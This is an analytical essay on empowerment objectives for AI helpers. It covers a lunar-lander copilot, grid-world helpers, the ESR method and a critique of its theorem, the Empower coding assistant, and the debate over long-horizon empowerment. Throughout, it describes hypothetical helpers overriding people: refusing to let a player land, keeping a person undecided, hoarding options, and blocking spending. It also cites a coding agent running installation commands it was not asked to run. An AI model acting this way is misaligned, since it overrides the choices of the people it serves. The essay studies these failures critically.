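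Uncertainty about the landing site makes the copilot more likely to refuse to land. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance of choosing the right site and gets no reward for landing at the wrong one. The expected reward for landing then drops from 50 to 35, below the 40 points from hovering at n = 7.

The actual game is less extreme in one respect, because it has a time limit and a penalty for exceeding it. Without these, a craft could stay up indefinitely, since fuel is unlimited in the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*. But a distant penalty may not change much. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 points after 1,000 steps counts for less than 0.01 points now.

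The variance shortcut would make the choice of horizon matter even more. Ignoring the landing action, if the hovering craft is equally likely to move left, move right or stay put at each step, the variance of its position after n steps is 2n/3. Variance therefore grows in proportion to n, while empowerment grows only with the logarithm of n. If the designer scaled the variance bonus so that hovering was again worth 40 at n = 7, it would be worth about 177 at n = 31, compared with 60 under true empowerment. For a craft that keeps its momentum, variance would grow even faster until the craft hit something.

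Shortening the horizon is only a partial fix. Random simulations lasting a few frames would give nearly the same result for a stable craft as for one about to crash, so the bonus would help the player much less. The copilot needs to look far enough ahead to prevent crashes, but it must not value flight so much that it keeps the player from landing.

### Immediate and longer-range choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues varied the horizon in their grids with the door and the dead-end corridor. They measured the leader's choice over n steps and also used a simpler measure, immediate choice, which is the entropy of the leader's next action. Computing immediate choice requires an estimate of how the leader behaves but no simulation of where the leader could go.

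Immediate choice is easy to compute, but it can be low either because someone has few options or because they have made up their mind. A leader that is equally likely to take any of four moves has 2 bits of immediate choice. If it takes one move 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it has about 0.24 bits, even though all four moves are available. Empowerment would be the same in both cases. A helper that maximized immediate choice could therefore have a reason to keep someone undecided.

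The discount factors help explain why the helper left the door shut with a short look-ahead and the lower factor, but opened it with a longer look-ahead and the higher factor. A benefit three steps away has a weight of 0.001 at γ = 0.1 and 0.343 at γ = 0.7. A perfect planner would still act on a benefit with the smaller weight if nothing else affected its score, but an agent that learns by trial and error could easily miss it.

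Du's method had failed in at least one of the two grids at horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, but a finer search by Franzmeyer and colleagues found that it worked in both at exactly 2 steps and at no other horizon. The method opened the door at 2 to 5 steps and left the corridor clear at 1 or 2. Du's original code used a horizon of 10 steps, at which the method failed in both grids.

The door result is surprising because a closed door keeps the same cells out of the leader's reach however far ahead the helper looks. An exact measure should have favoured opening it at any long horizon. The block experiment suggests a possible cause. Its estimate counted the final positions of the blocks as well as the person. The person could not move the blocks, so the blocks could end up in different positions only if the simulations included the helper's moves too. This fits Franzmeyer and colleagues' suspicion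 that the approximation mixes the helper's empowerment with the leader's. In a simulation of the door grid, the helper might open the door by stepping on the switch by chance, so the leader would appear to have access before the real helper had acted. A longer horizon would make this more likely by giving the simulated helper more time to reach the switch.

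## A helper trained on a fading horizon, and the theorem about long horizons

Du's method worked on both of Franzmeyer's grids only when it looked exactly two steps ahead, so a designer who fixes n in advance could easily choose a value that fails. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces the fixed cut-off with a horizon that fades. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), measures how much the person's current action affects a future state that is usually near and occasionally far away. A theorem in the paper links empowerment over long horizons to the reward a person receives.

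### Sampling the future

To choose the future state, ESR moves forward one step at a time and stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. The number of steps K therefore follows a geometric distribution:

P(K = k) = (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹

At γ = 0.9, the average sampled distance is 10 steps. About half the samples fall within seven steps, 12% lie beyond 20 and 0.5% lie beyond 50. An orchard that first bears fruit after 200 steps has a nonzero weight, but it is less than one in a billion. At γ = 0.99, the average is 100 steps and 13% of samples lie beyond 200.

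Effective empowerment at one moment is the information that the person's action aₜ carries about the sampled state s⁺, given the current state sₜ. The helper maximizes a discounted sum of these values:

E = I(a₀; s⁺ | s₀) + γI(a₁; s⁺ | s₁) + γ²I(a₂; s⁺ | s₂) + …

Each term concerns a single action, so if a person has five possible moves, each step contributes at most log₂(5), or 2.32 bits. The same γ controls both the sampling and the sum, which makes the helper look further ahead. At γ = 0.9, a typical contribution comes from an action about nine steps from now and a state about ten steps after that, or about 19 steps ahead in total.

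Effective empowerment counts what people do with their options, which protects it from rewarding useless ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One helper blocks all four goals but gives the person a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. Another freezes the switches and makes every goal attainable. Maximum empowerment is 9 bits with the first helper and 3.7 bits with the second, so a helper that maximizes it would choose the board.

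A longer horizon makes this worse. The measure counts distinct histories, so each extra step adds 3 bits to the board's score, and at ten steps the board scores 30 bits and the useful helper 5.4. But a person who acts only to reach a goal never touches the switches. That person's actual behaviour carries 0 bits of information with the board and 2 bits with the useful helper, so measuring actual behaviour ranks the two correctly.

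The drawback is that an option adds nothing to a person's effective empowerment until they use it. If someone has never crossed the river, a new bridge counts only once they start to cross. If they take months to change their habits, a helper that looks 19 steps ahead could treat the bridge as worthless.

### Learning the score from experience

Du's helper had to simulate possible futures, whereas ESR learns from records of what happened. It trains three representations, which are functions that turn a situation into a list of numbers. The first describes the current state together with the actions of the helper and the person, the second leaves out the person's action, and the third describes a future state. Training is contrastive, meaning it raises the match between a situation and the future that followed it, and lowers the match with futures taken from other moments. Subtracting the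 second representation's match from the first's gives a score that estimates, up to a constant, log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)], the log of how many times more likely the person's action made that future. If a state follows one action 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time averaged over the person's usual actions, the score is log₂(4), or 2 bits. The average score over many samples is the mutual information, which the helper learns to maximize by reinforcement learning.

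Long horizons are harder to learn this way. Each score depends on one randomly sampled future, so it can be very noisy. Myers and colleagues derive a formula that averages out this randomness. They suggest using it when scores are noisy or γ is close to 1, but it worked less well in practice because it requires a further assumption about the representations. The helper also learns by trial and error alongside the person, and it needs records of at least 200 steps to learn how an action affects the world 200 steps later.

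In the blocks task, ESR performed about as well as Du's method with two blocks and much better with five, seven or ten. In Overcooked, a cooking game in which the helper shares a kitchen with a simulated person, ESR scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens. A helper that acted at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3, and Du's method scored 36.7, 5.7 and 5.1. No real people took part in these experiments.

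### The greedy helper

Myers and colleagues also trained a greedy version of the helper that always took the action with the highest immediate score. To do this, they set γ to 0 in Q-learning, the algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each of the helper's actions. In the blocks task, the greedy helper did far worse than the standard one, which used γ = 0.9.

This experiment changed the planning discount. The paper doesn't mention changing the γ that determines how far ahead the sampled states lie, so the greedy helper presumably still measured the person's influence over about ten steps. But it ignored improvements that would take more than one move. If clearing a path requires moving a block twice and the first move alone gains nothing, a greedy helper has no reason to make it.

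The result is therefore good evidence that a helper needs to plan, but little evidence about how far ahead it should count the person's options. Setting the sampling γ to 0 would have tested that, because the helper would have considered only the next state. The comparison also covers only two values, 0 and 0.9. A helper with γ = 0.99 might have done better still, or it might have run into the problems that long horizons cause elsewhere.

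### Theorem 3.1

The theorem concerns a person who is Boltzmann-rational, meaning they are more likely to choose better actions but never certain to. They choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how consistently they choose well. If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

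Let J be the person's average reward over many possible reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under two assumptions, about how rewards vary and which states the person can reach, Theorem 3.1 states that for sufficiently large γ:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here e is about 2.718. Rearranging gives J ≥ (e/β)√E, so effective empowerment sets a minimum for average reward. The proof uses natural logarithms, so E is in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). At β = 2, 0.25 nats of effective empowerment would guarantee an average reward of at least 0.68.

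A higher minimum does not imply a higher reward. Suppose one helper gives the person 0.25 nats of effective empowerment and an average reward of 0.70, while another gives 0.09 nats and an average reward of 0.90. Both satisfy the theorem, since the minimum for the second is only 0.41. Maximizing effective empowerment would select the first helper, and the person would be worse off. The guarantee is also an average over people with different rewards, so a particular person can receive much less.

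### How the proof works

The proof connects empowerment to reward through three inequalities, where R is the person's reward function:

E ≤ I(s⁺; a₀, …, a_K) ≤ I(R; a₀, …, a_K) ≤ (βJ/e)²

In this chain, K is the length of a block of actions, not the sampling distance.

The first inequality replaces the discounted sum with the information that a whole block of actions carries about the future. Myers and colleagues justify this with the chain rule, under which the information in a sequence is the sum of what each action adds. But the chain rule applies only when all the actions are measured against the same future state, and the definition samples a new one at every step. The replacement makes sense only if the sampled state is so far away that it hardly matters which step it is counted from.

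The second inequality relies on the same idea. As γ approaches 1, the sampled state moves further into the future. If the effects of any single action eventually wear off, the distribution of that state then depends only on the long-run share of time the person spends in each state, which depends on what the person wants (R). Present actions can therefore carry information about the distant future only through what they reveal about R, so they carry at most as much information about that future as they do about R.

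For example, suppose someone chooses to look at a map of either the coast or the mountains, and ten years later lives in the place they looked at. Looking at the map changed nothing, but which map they chose predicts where they end up. In the limit that the proof uses, effective empowerment measures this kind of connection and no longer measures how much the person's present action changes the world.

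The third inequality relates what a person's actions reveal to what the person gains. If all options are about equally good, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses almost at random and reveals almost nothing. So when a choice does reveal a lot, some options must have been better than others. A supporting result in the paper shows that when values lie between 0 and 1, a choice can reveal at most (β/e)² nats.

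The proof then makes this limit smaller by multiplying it by the square of the person's average value, a step the supporting result doesn't justify. For example, suppose the person chooses between two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with each equally likely to be the good one. At β = 1, the choice reveals 0.111 nats about which is better. The average value is 0.73, so the proof's limit would be (0.73/e)², or 0.072 nats, which is less than the choice actually reveals. The proof as written therefore has a gap, though the theorem could still be true because E could be well below what the actions reveal.

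### Testing the bound at γ = 0.9

The theorem holds only for sufficiently large γ, and the proof gives no threshold, so the 0.9 used in the experiments may not be large enough. An invented world with two rooms is simple enough to check this by calculation. At each step, the person chooses which room to be in next. The rooms' values add up to 1, with every split equally likely, so the world meets both of the theorem's assumptions. β is 1.

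The theorem scales rewards by 1 − γ to keep lifetime totals between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a step in the better room is worth at most 0.1 more than a step in the other, so the person picks the better room at most about 52% of the time. The sampled state is the next one 10% of the time, and then it matches the person's choice. Otherwise the person has chosen again since, almost at random. So the sampled room matches the original choice about 55% of the time, which gives 0.0072 bits per step and 0.072 bits in total.

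| γ | Average look-ahead | Effective empowerment | Minimum reward implied by the bound | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.072 bits | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.0072 bits | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.0007 bits | 0.06 | 0.50 |

At γ = 0.9, the bound is higher than the reward the person gets, so it fails. It holds once γ reaches about 0.93. For a person who chooses more randomly, with β = 0.1, it holds only above about 0.9993, which is an average look-ahead of roughly 1,500 steps. At β = 2, it already holds at γ = 0.9. How large γ must be to count as "sufficiently large" therefore depends on how rational the person is, so we can't assume the theorem covers the experiments.

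Where the bound does hold, it soon becomes too weak to be useful. The person always has full control over the next room, but each tenfold increase in the look-ahead reduces effective empowerment tenfold because their later choices keep overwriting the present one. A long horizon can therefore also flatten the landscape by pushing all scores toward zero. Raising β to 100 at γ = 0.99 would give the person clearer preferences, but the minimum could still not exceed 0.23, because a choice between two rooms carries at most 1 bit.

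These figures assume that rewards are never negative, consistent with the proof, which assumes values between 0 and 1. However, the paper also describes the rewards as averaging zero. On that scale, this near-random person would have an average reward close to zero, and the bound would fail at all three values of γ.

### Closing steps

One of the theorem's assumptions is ergodicity. In the paper's version, the person and the helper must be able to behave in some way that gives every state a positive probability of being reached from s₀. The proof needs the stronger condition that the distant future no longer depends on where the person is now or what they do next.

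An irreversible step breaks this stronger condition. In the lander game, a hovering craft can reach every position in the air as well as the ground, so a world that starts with the craft hovering could satisfy the assumption as stated. But once the craft has landed for good, its state never changes, so the effect of the decision to land is permanent. If s₀ can be any state, including the ground, the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply to landing.

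An invented example with two islands shows that the difference matters. A person at a harbour can wait or move permanently to either island. Every state is reachable from the harbour, so the assumption holds if the person starts there. Suppose β is 0.1, so the person chooses almost at random. Since J is at most 1, the theorem would imply that √E is at most 0.1/e, or 0.037. But the person's actions completely determine which island they end up on, so effective empowerment is about 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, as γ approaches 1. This makes √E about 0.83, more than 20 times the bound, and looking further ahead doesn't help.

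Myers and colleagues point out that a world satisfies the assumption automatically if it resets to a starting state that could be any state. A game that restarts this way after each landing would qualify, because no landing is permanent. A person who spends their savings gets no reset, so the theorem can't be used to rule out option hoarding. The paper acknowledges the practical risk separately, using the example of a family deciding to have a child.

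### Assumptions about the person

The assumption about rewards is also less neutral than it sounds. It divides a fixed amount of value among all the states, with every division equally likely. With 100 states, the best state has on average only about 5% of the total value, and the chance that some state has more than half is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. People with one clear destination therefore contribute almost nothing to the average, even though each simulated person in the blocks task wanted to reach a single cell.

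Myers and colleagues say they can extend the argument to other distributions of rewards by adding a correction that favours states more people are likely to want. The designer would then need to know something about people's goals, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Boltzmann rationality also assumes that the person knows how the helper will behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. One delivers the intended goal 90% of the time, while the other swaps the goals, so the person never gets what they want. If the person behaves the same way with both interfaces, their actions carry 0.9 bits of information about the outcome with either one. The theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes the person would notice the swap and choose the opposite action. Someone who took a month to notice would go that month without getting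 what they wanted, while the helper's score stayed high.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the person discounts future rewards with the same γ as the helper, so their horizons match. Its guarantee doesn't cover cases where the horizons differ, as they do in the bridge example with the 200-step orchard and the 15-step stay.

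## A coding assistant that stops at the next decision

The greedy helper did badly in the blocks task because it ignored anything that took more than one move. A coding assistant called Empower is just as short-sighted by design, yet most people who tried it preferred it to an ordinary one. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* explains how to fine-tune a language model (train it further on a narrower task) to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. The researchers wanted to fix a common annoyance, where a programmer accepts a long block of suggested code and then has to repair the one part that rests on a wrong assumption.

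The assistant proposes text to add to the end of the program. The programmer accepts or rejects it and then types something, or declares the program finished. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the paper treats the next token the programmer types as their action.

### How far ahead the objective looks

The objective is the programmer's effective empowerment:

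E = I(next token; future text | text so far)

According to the paper, this is the objective of Myers and colleagues with γ set to 0. The discounted sum over later actions then reduces to its first term, so only the next token counts.

Computing this exactly would require a forecast of how the program would develop after each possible token. The researchers use an upper bound instead. The information equals the uncertainty about the token beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the future text:

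E = H(token | text so far) − H(token | future text, text so far)

The second term is never negative, so dropping it gives a value at least as high as the true one. It is also the only term that involves the future. The remaining term measures how hard the next token is to predict, which an ordinary language model can estimate.

In the paper's formal model, dropping the second term changes almost nothing. The state is the whole program text, and whatever the programmer types stays in it, so anyone who saw a later version could read the token. Unless the programmer finishes, that term is zero whether the later version is one token away or a thousand, so the look-ahead horizon has no effect on the score. Salge and colleagues' agent that senses all its past actions has the same problem. An even choice between calling a variable `total` or `result` scores 1 bit, the same as an even choice between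 two database designs.

### Where a suggestion ends

To build its training examples, Empower takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and uses a language model to compute how likely the following text is. It keeps the longest stretch for which

−log₂ P(stretch | text so far) < η

The left side is the stretch's total surprise in bits, and η is a threshold that the designer chooses. The assistant then learns to write stretches below this threshold and stop. In the simulations, η was 0.32, so a stretch needed a probability above about 80%. In the study with people, η was 4, so the probability only had to exceed 6.25%.

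One of the study's problems was to simulate a player walking on a grid with lava squares. The starter code contains functions for reading the input. Suppose the programmer has typed `def main():` and then `n, grid =`. The table shows one way the program could continue, with invented probabilities:

| Next piece of code | Probability | Probability of the whole stretch | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
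| `read_grid()` | 98% | 98% | 0.03 bits |
| `r, c, d = read_starting_position()` | 95% | 93% | 0.10 bits |
| `q = read_q()` | 93% | 87% | 0.21 bits |
| `for _ in range(q):` | 50% | 43% | 1.21 bits |
| `move = read_next_move()` | 95% | 41% | 1.28 bits |
| `if move == "MOVE":` | 50% | 21% | 2.28 bits |
| `if d == "U":` | 25% | 5% | 4.28 bits |

At η = 0.32, the suggestion ends after `q = read_q()`, and the programmer decides whether to start the loop or first set up a table of directions. At η = 4, it runs through that choice and another one, and ends just before the code that handles each direction. (The real rule counts single tokens, so it can also stop in the middle of a line.)

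Because η is a budget for total surprise, a suggestion doesn't always end at a decision. With a budget of 0.32 bits, a suggestion whose tokens are each 98% certain stops after ten tokens, even if it contains no real choice. If the budget is 4 bits, a suggestion can run through three 50/50 choices and stop before the fourth.

The estimate also depends on which line the programmer happened to write. Suppose nine programmers in ten write one line and the tenth writes another. The average surprise is 0.47 bits, but the rule counts 0.15 bits if the program contains the common line and 3.32 bits if it contains the rare one. At η = 0.32, the rule can continue past this choice in the first program but stops there in the second.

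### Simulated programmers

The researchers trained the assistants on 4,138 contest questions from the website Codeforces, each with one attempted solution. The language model Gemma-3-27B-it wrote the solutions and also acted as the programmer in the main tests, so the assistants had learned from text in their user's style. The model that computed the probabilities received only the code so far, without the question.

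The simulated programmer attempted 554 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, adding up to 10 tokens per turn for at most 50 turns. The table gives the share of programs that passed every test:

| Assistant model | Empower | Fine-tuned on next 20 tokens | Fine-tuned on next 10 tokens | Untrained, 10-token limit | Untrained, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
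| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 6.2% | 8.6% |

Cutting suggestions to a fixed short length gave little or no benefit, which suggests that where a suggestion ends matters as well as its length.

When the programmer was a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, Empower still came first for all three assistants. But with Qwen3-8B as the assistant, it beat the best baseline by only 21.8% to 19.8%, a difference within the margin of error. This programmer accepted the untrained assistants' 10-token suggestions more often than Empower's, but solved fewer problems with them.

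The preprint of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports in its abstract an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the detailed results don't support that figure. Compared with fine-tuning on the next 20 tokens, the average gain is about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only one of the six pairings comes close, at 191%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the figure.

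### Eighteen real programmers

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, while the other was used without that training and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

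| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015), and so was its 31% higher acceptance rate (p = 0.0002). It made 38% fewer suggestions. Participants also tended to rate its suggestions as more relevant, by 61% to 39%, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance in so small a group (p = 0.24).

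It is less clear why participants preferred Empower. Multiplying the number of suggestions by their length gives about 9,000 characters of suggested code per person with Empower and 27,000 with the baseline, so participants may have liked having less to read. A third assistant that made equally few and short suggestions, but stopped at random places, would have helped show whether Empower's choice of stopping point mattered. Acceptance also depends heavily on timing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a two-month trial in which delaying code suggestions raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6%, a much larger change than the one Empower produced.

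The researchers chose η = 4 for the study because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. So although the training text contained no human feedback, people's preferences still determined how much the assistant would write before handing back control.

### Why autocompletion can be short-sighted

Participants received 208 suggestions in 15 minutes, or about one every four seconds. A bad suggestion wastes the time it takes to read, plus the time it takes to delete if the programmer accepts it. The assistant does no long-range planning, but this does little harm because the programmer does all of it and makes another decision almost immediately.

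Empower also has little opportunity or incentive to hoard options. The lander's copilot could override the player, but Empower only suggests text, and the programmer can finish at any time. The copilot was also rewarded for each moment that options stayed open. Empower instead learns by imitating predictable text, so it suggests a closing step, such as the line that ends a function, when that is the next predictable piece.

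### Predictable lines with late costs

Suppose a programmer is building a booking system and the assistant suggests `created_at = datetime.now()`, which records the time without a time zone. If nine in ten programmers would write this line, it adds only 0.15 bits and passes even the strict threshold, so Empower would write it. If the business opens an office abroad six weeks later, someone has to work out which time zone each stored booking refers to. Yet Empower would stop at a variable name that is hard to predict, even though the name takes seconds to change.

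Looking further ahead wouldn't solve this problem. A choice can't carry more information about the future than the uncertainty in the choice itself, which is 0.47 bits here at any horizon. Effective empowerment is low when programmers nearly always make the same choice, even if that choice creates a lot of work later. The original, maximum-based measure would count both ways of storing the time as options, but it doesn't account for the work of switching between them later.

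*SlopCodeBench* (2026) gives some idea of how design problems build up when coding agents repeatedly extend their own work. The structure of the code deteriorated in 77% of runs. Better prompts reduced the initial problems by up to 62.3% but did not stop the decline. These tests of agents in general aren't direct evidence about Empower, but they cover a stage of a project that a single contest problem doesn't reach.

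*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends considering five things before an agent acts without approval: whether the action is reversible, how widely it affects others, how confident the agent is about the user's intent, what the action costs, and how new it is. Empower's threshold most resembles the confidence test. The guide's policy always requires approval to delete a file, but Empower's rule allows a deletion with a probability of 99% because it adds only about 0.01 bits. This is tolerable in autocompletion, where the programmer reads the line before running it, but an agent with access to the computer may delete the file before the programmer sees the command.

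### Agents that work for hours

The researchers suggest that their approach could extend to agents that take a person's predictable actions automatically. Coding agents already edit files and run commands for some time before reporting back. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the median turn in its agent Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. *LongHorizon-Harness* (August 2026) describes frontier coding agents as able to work on a single project for hours.

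Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent writes 30,000 tokens in three hours, with an average surprise of 0.2 bits per token. The total is 6,000 bits, so at η = 4 the agent would stop about 1,500 times, or once every seven seconds. To reduce this to three stops, the designer would need to raise η to about 1,500 bits. Each stretch between stops could then contain the equivalent of 1,500 even two-way choices, and the agent would stop wherever the budget ran out, whether or not the next choice was important.

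Even occasional stops take a lot of the programmer's time if they interrupt other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes after an interruption to bug fixing, and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. At ten minutes each, 18 interruptions would use up the whole three hours. Programmers can also step in themselves, but only if they are watching. *SWE-chat* (2026) examines real sessions with coding agents. In one, a user asked for a change to a README file, saw the agent running installation commands instead, and stopped it.

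An agent could instead raise only the decisions that matter, if it could identify them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) tested an agent that asks the programmer questions about design decisions. Some questions raised useful ideas that participants had not considered, but others were irrelevant or too detailed. Some participants also tended to answer "yes" without thinking critically. The paper calls finding the critical decisions an open problem. Asking at the right moment may not be enough either. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) argues that people make short-sighted decisions when they approve a step without seeing its later consequences, and proposes simulating those consequences.

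There appears to be no published test of Empower on an agent that works for hours. Its study sessions lasted 15 minutes per assistant, and the researchers left coding tasks beyond contest problems to future work. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) comes closest to a longer look-ahead for text. It uses a fading horizon, like that of Myers and colleagues, to estimate effective empowerment from records of agents playing text games, browsing the web and using tools. In small games, its estimates closely matched exact calculations.

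However, Song and colleagues measure the agent's influence over its own future to evaluate the agent, and they leave training on such a measure to future work. A helper would need to estimate the programmer's influence instead. If the programmer sends only two or three messages during a three-hour run, the helper has very few actions from which to estimate that influence.

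## The dispute over long-run empowerment: saving, spending and commitment

The coding assistant Empower looks one token ahead and leaves all longer planning to the programmer. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues for a very long horizon in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. He claims that such a system would not need a detailed model of human values if it looked far enough ahead, because empowering people would serve those values whatever they were. Stephen Zhao objected in a comment on the essay that a helper with a very long horizon would never let people spend their money.

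### Why long plans look alike

Cannell, like Franzmeyer and colleagues, starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that people with different goals benefit from many of the same resources. Someone who wants to found a hospital and someone who wants to sail round the world both do better with health, money and knowledge. According to Cannell, the further ahead people plan, the more alike their best plans become, until nearly all follow a single "golden path" that empowerment measures directly.

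His argument has three premises: plans converge on empowerment in realistic environments, an approximate measure of empowerment is useful to an AGI, and an AGI will learn models of itself and of other people. He says anyone who accepts all three should also accept that a selfish AGI and an altruistic one differ only in whose empowerment they maximize. Designers could then use the mechanisms of a dangerous, power-seeking AI to empower people.

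That conclusion is about how to build the helper. Whether people would like the result depends on the convergence premise, which Cannell qualifies. He claims that the helper does what a person would want if that person were selfish or planned far enough ahead. In his comments, he adds that the match becomes exact only as the person's discount factor approaches 1, so that next century matters to them as much as today.

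Cannell allows an exception for people who discount the future more heavily. He accepts that an empowerment-maximizing helper favours saving and investing over spending, and proposes that it use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The word "almost" in his title refers to this exception.

He also believes that plans converge quickly by human standards. He estimates that 32 years contain about 10¹¹ "neural clock cycles", at 100 per second, far more than in any experiment where empowerment has proved useful. But those experiments mostly show that empowered agents behave sensibly, and do not show that agents with different goals choose the same actions. The number of cycles in a life is also little help in predicting when someone will want to use what they have gathered.

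The hospital founder and the sailor may save in the same way for twenty years before one buys a building and the other a boat. Empowerment is a good guide to helping them both until the purchase, which may reduce it. Their convergence is therefore a reason to help people build up resources, but the helper can't use it to decide when to let people spend them.

### The trouble with a cutoff

Zhao asks where the "long term" should begin. Too short a cutoff makes the help short-sighted, while too long a cutoff leads the helper to keep the person hoarding money. A fixed cutoff also causes odd behaviour near its edge, so he suspects it would have to change with circumstances, and he thinks such a cutoff would be hard to build.

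Suppose a helper looks exactly ten years ahead, and the person can choose between two savings accounts. One pays out after nine years and eleven months, the other after ten years and one month. The helper counts money in the first account as available and money in the second as lost. Just over a month after the person opens the second account, its payout is less than ten years away and the helper counts the money in full, although nothing about the account has changed.

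Making the helper more intelligent would not remove the need to choose a horizon. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI, an idealized agent meant to cope with any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI's definition leaves a designer almost nothing to adjust, but the designer still has to set the horizon.

### A trip that is always a year away

An invented example shows how different kinds of horizon affect spending. A person has $16,000 in savings and could buy one thing for every $1,000, which gives 16 options, or 4 bits. A trip costs $8,000 and would leave 8 options, or 3 bits. The helper scores one point per bit per day. Following Cannell's proposal, it also adds B points on the day of departure, where B is its learned estimate of what the trip is worth to the person.

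First, let the helper add up the points for the next 365 days and ignore everything later. If the person leaves on day d, the total is:

4(d − 1) + 3(366 − d) + B = 1,094 + d + B

The total rises with d, so the best plan is to leave on day 365. That scores 364 points more than leaving today, however much the trip is worth. The next morning, the 365-day window starts a day later and the calculation gives the same result, so the helper again recommends leaving in 364 days, and the person never goes.

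If the helper instead has a fixed end date, such as 31 December ten years from now, it still prefers to wait, but the person leaves when the last day arrives, provided that B is more than 1. With a planning discount instead of a cutoff, the helper compares B with the discounted value of keeping the extra bit forever, which is 1/(1 − γ), so it recommends leaving either at once or never, as with the hovering lander.

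| How the helper counts future days | Trip worth 50 points | Trip worth 500 points |
|---|---|---|
| Next 365 days, moving forward daily | Never | Never |
| Fixed end date | On the last day | On the last day |
| γ = 0.99 per day | Never | Today |
| γ = 0.999 per day | Never | Never |

Here a moving cutoff of two days has the same effect as one of a year, although Zhao blames hoarding on long cutoffs. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove this with an agent that can collect a reward at any time and gets a slightly larger one for waiting. With a moving horizon of two steps, the agent plans to collect 2/3 of a point on the next step, but when that step arrives it decides to wait again, and it never collects anything. With a planning discount, it eventually stops waiting. At γ = 0.9, for example, it collects 3/4 of a point on the third step, according to their formula.

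A constant discount prevents this change of mind because each day's delay shrinks every later reward by the same proportion, so the ranking of dates stays the same. But a consistent plan can still be never to spend, as the table shows. The agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example gains less and less from each further delay, whereas the person with savings keeps an extra bit every day.

The helper can't escape by anticipating that it will reschedule without defeating the purpose of a moving horizon. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) explains why in its analysis of investment decisions. Today's plan would have to take account of tomorrow's horizon, which lies one day further off, and then of the next day's, so the horizon would recede into the distant future.

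A fixed end date avoids the problem only if the designer knows when the person's time will run out. In year eight of ten, the person might become too ill to travel. Lattimore and Hutter note that a constant daily risk of death works like a planning discount. For someone with an average of 40 years left, the risk would be about 1 in 14,600 per day, so the helper would recommend the trip only if it were worth more than 14,600 points.

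A helper that maximized only empowerment would have B = 0 and would not recommend the trip under any of these rules. After a fixed end date it would stop objecting, but only because nothing would affect its score any more.

These results are a problem for Cannell's limit, in which γ approaches 1, because what an agent gives up by spending, 1/(1 − γ), then grows without bound. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives an example in which an agent can collect a single reward of (k − 1)/k at step k. An agent that lives for m steps does best by waiting until step m. As m goes to infinity, the agent waits forever and gets nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked. Hutter comments that "immortal agents are lazy". So even if empowerment matched a person's values perfectly in this limit, the best plan by both standards could be worthless. Cannell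 expects future people to be potentially immortal and to discount the future less, which would bring them closer to this case.

### Losing options for a while, for good or in exchange

The problem extends beyond money. Zhao says people sometimes want to commit to a decision even though it reduces their empowerment, and gives the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. In their discussion of safety risks, Myers and colleagues describe a family that has a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. They say an assistant should not hinder such a family, but nothing in their objective prevents it from doing so.

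A longer look-ahead affects these cases differently, depending on what happens to the options:

| What happens to the options | Examples | Effect of a longer look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| They return later | Submarine dive, two days tied to a tree, family holidays | The loss shrinks once the helper looks past their return |
| They never return | Landing a craft that cannot take off again, an expensive meal eaten alone | The loss remains and may grow |
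| The person gets others in exchange | Tuition for a qualification, money for time with friends | The helper can count the gain if it looks far enough ahead and its model includes it |

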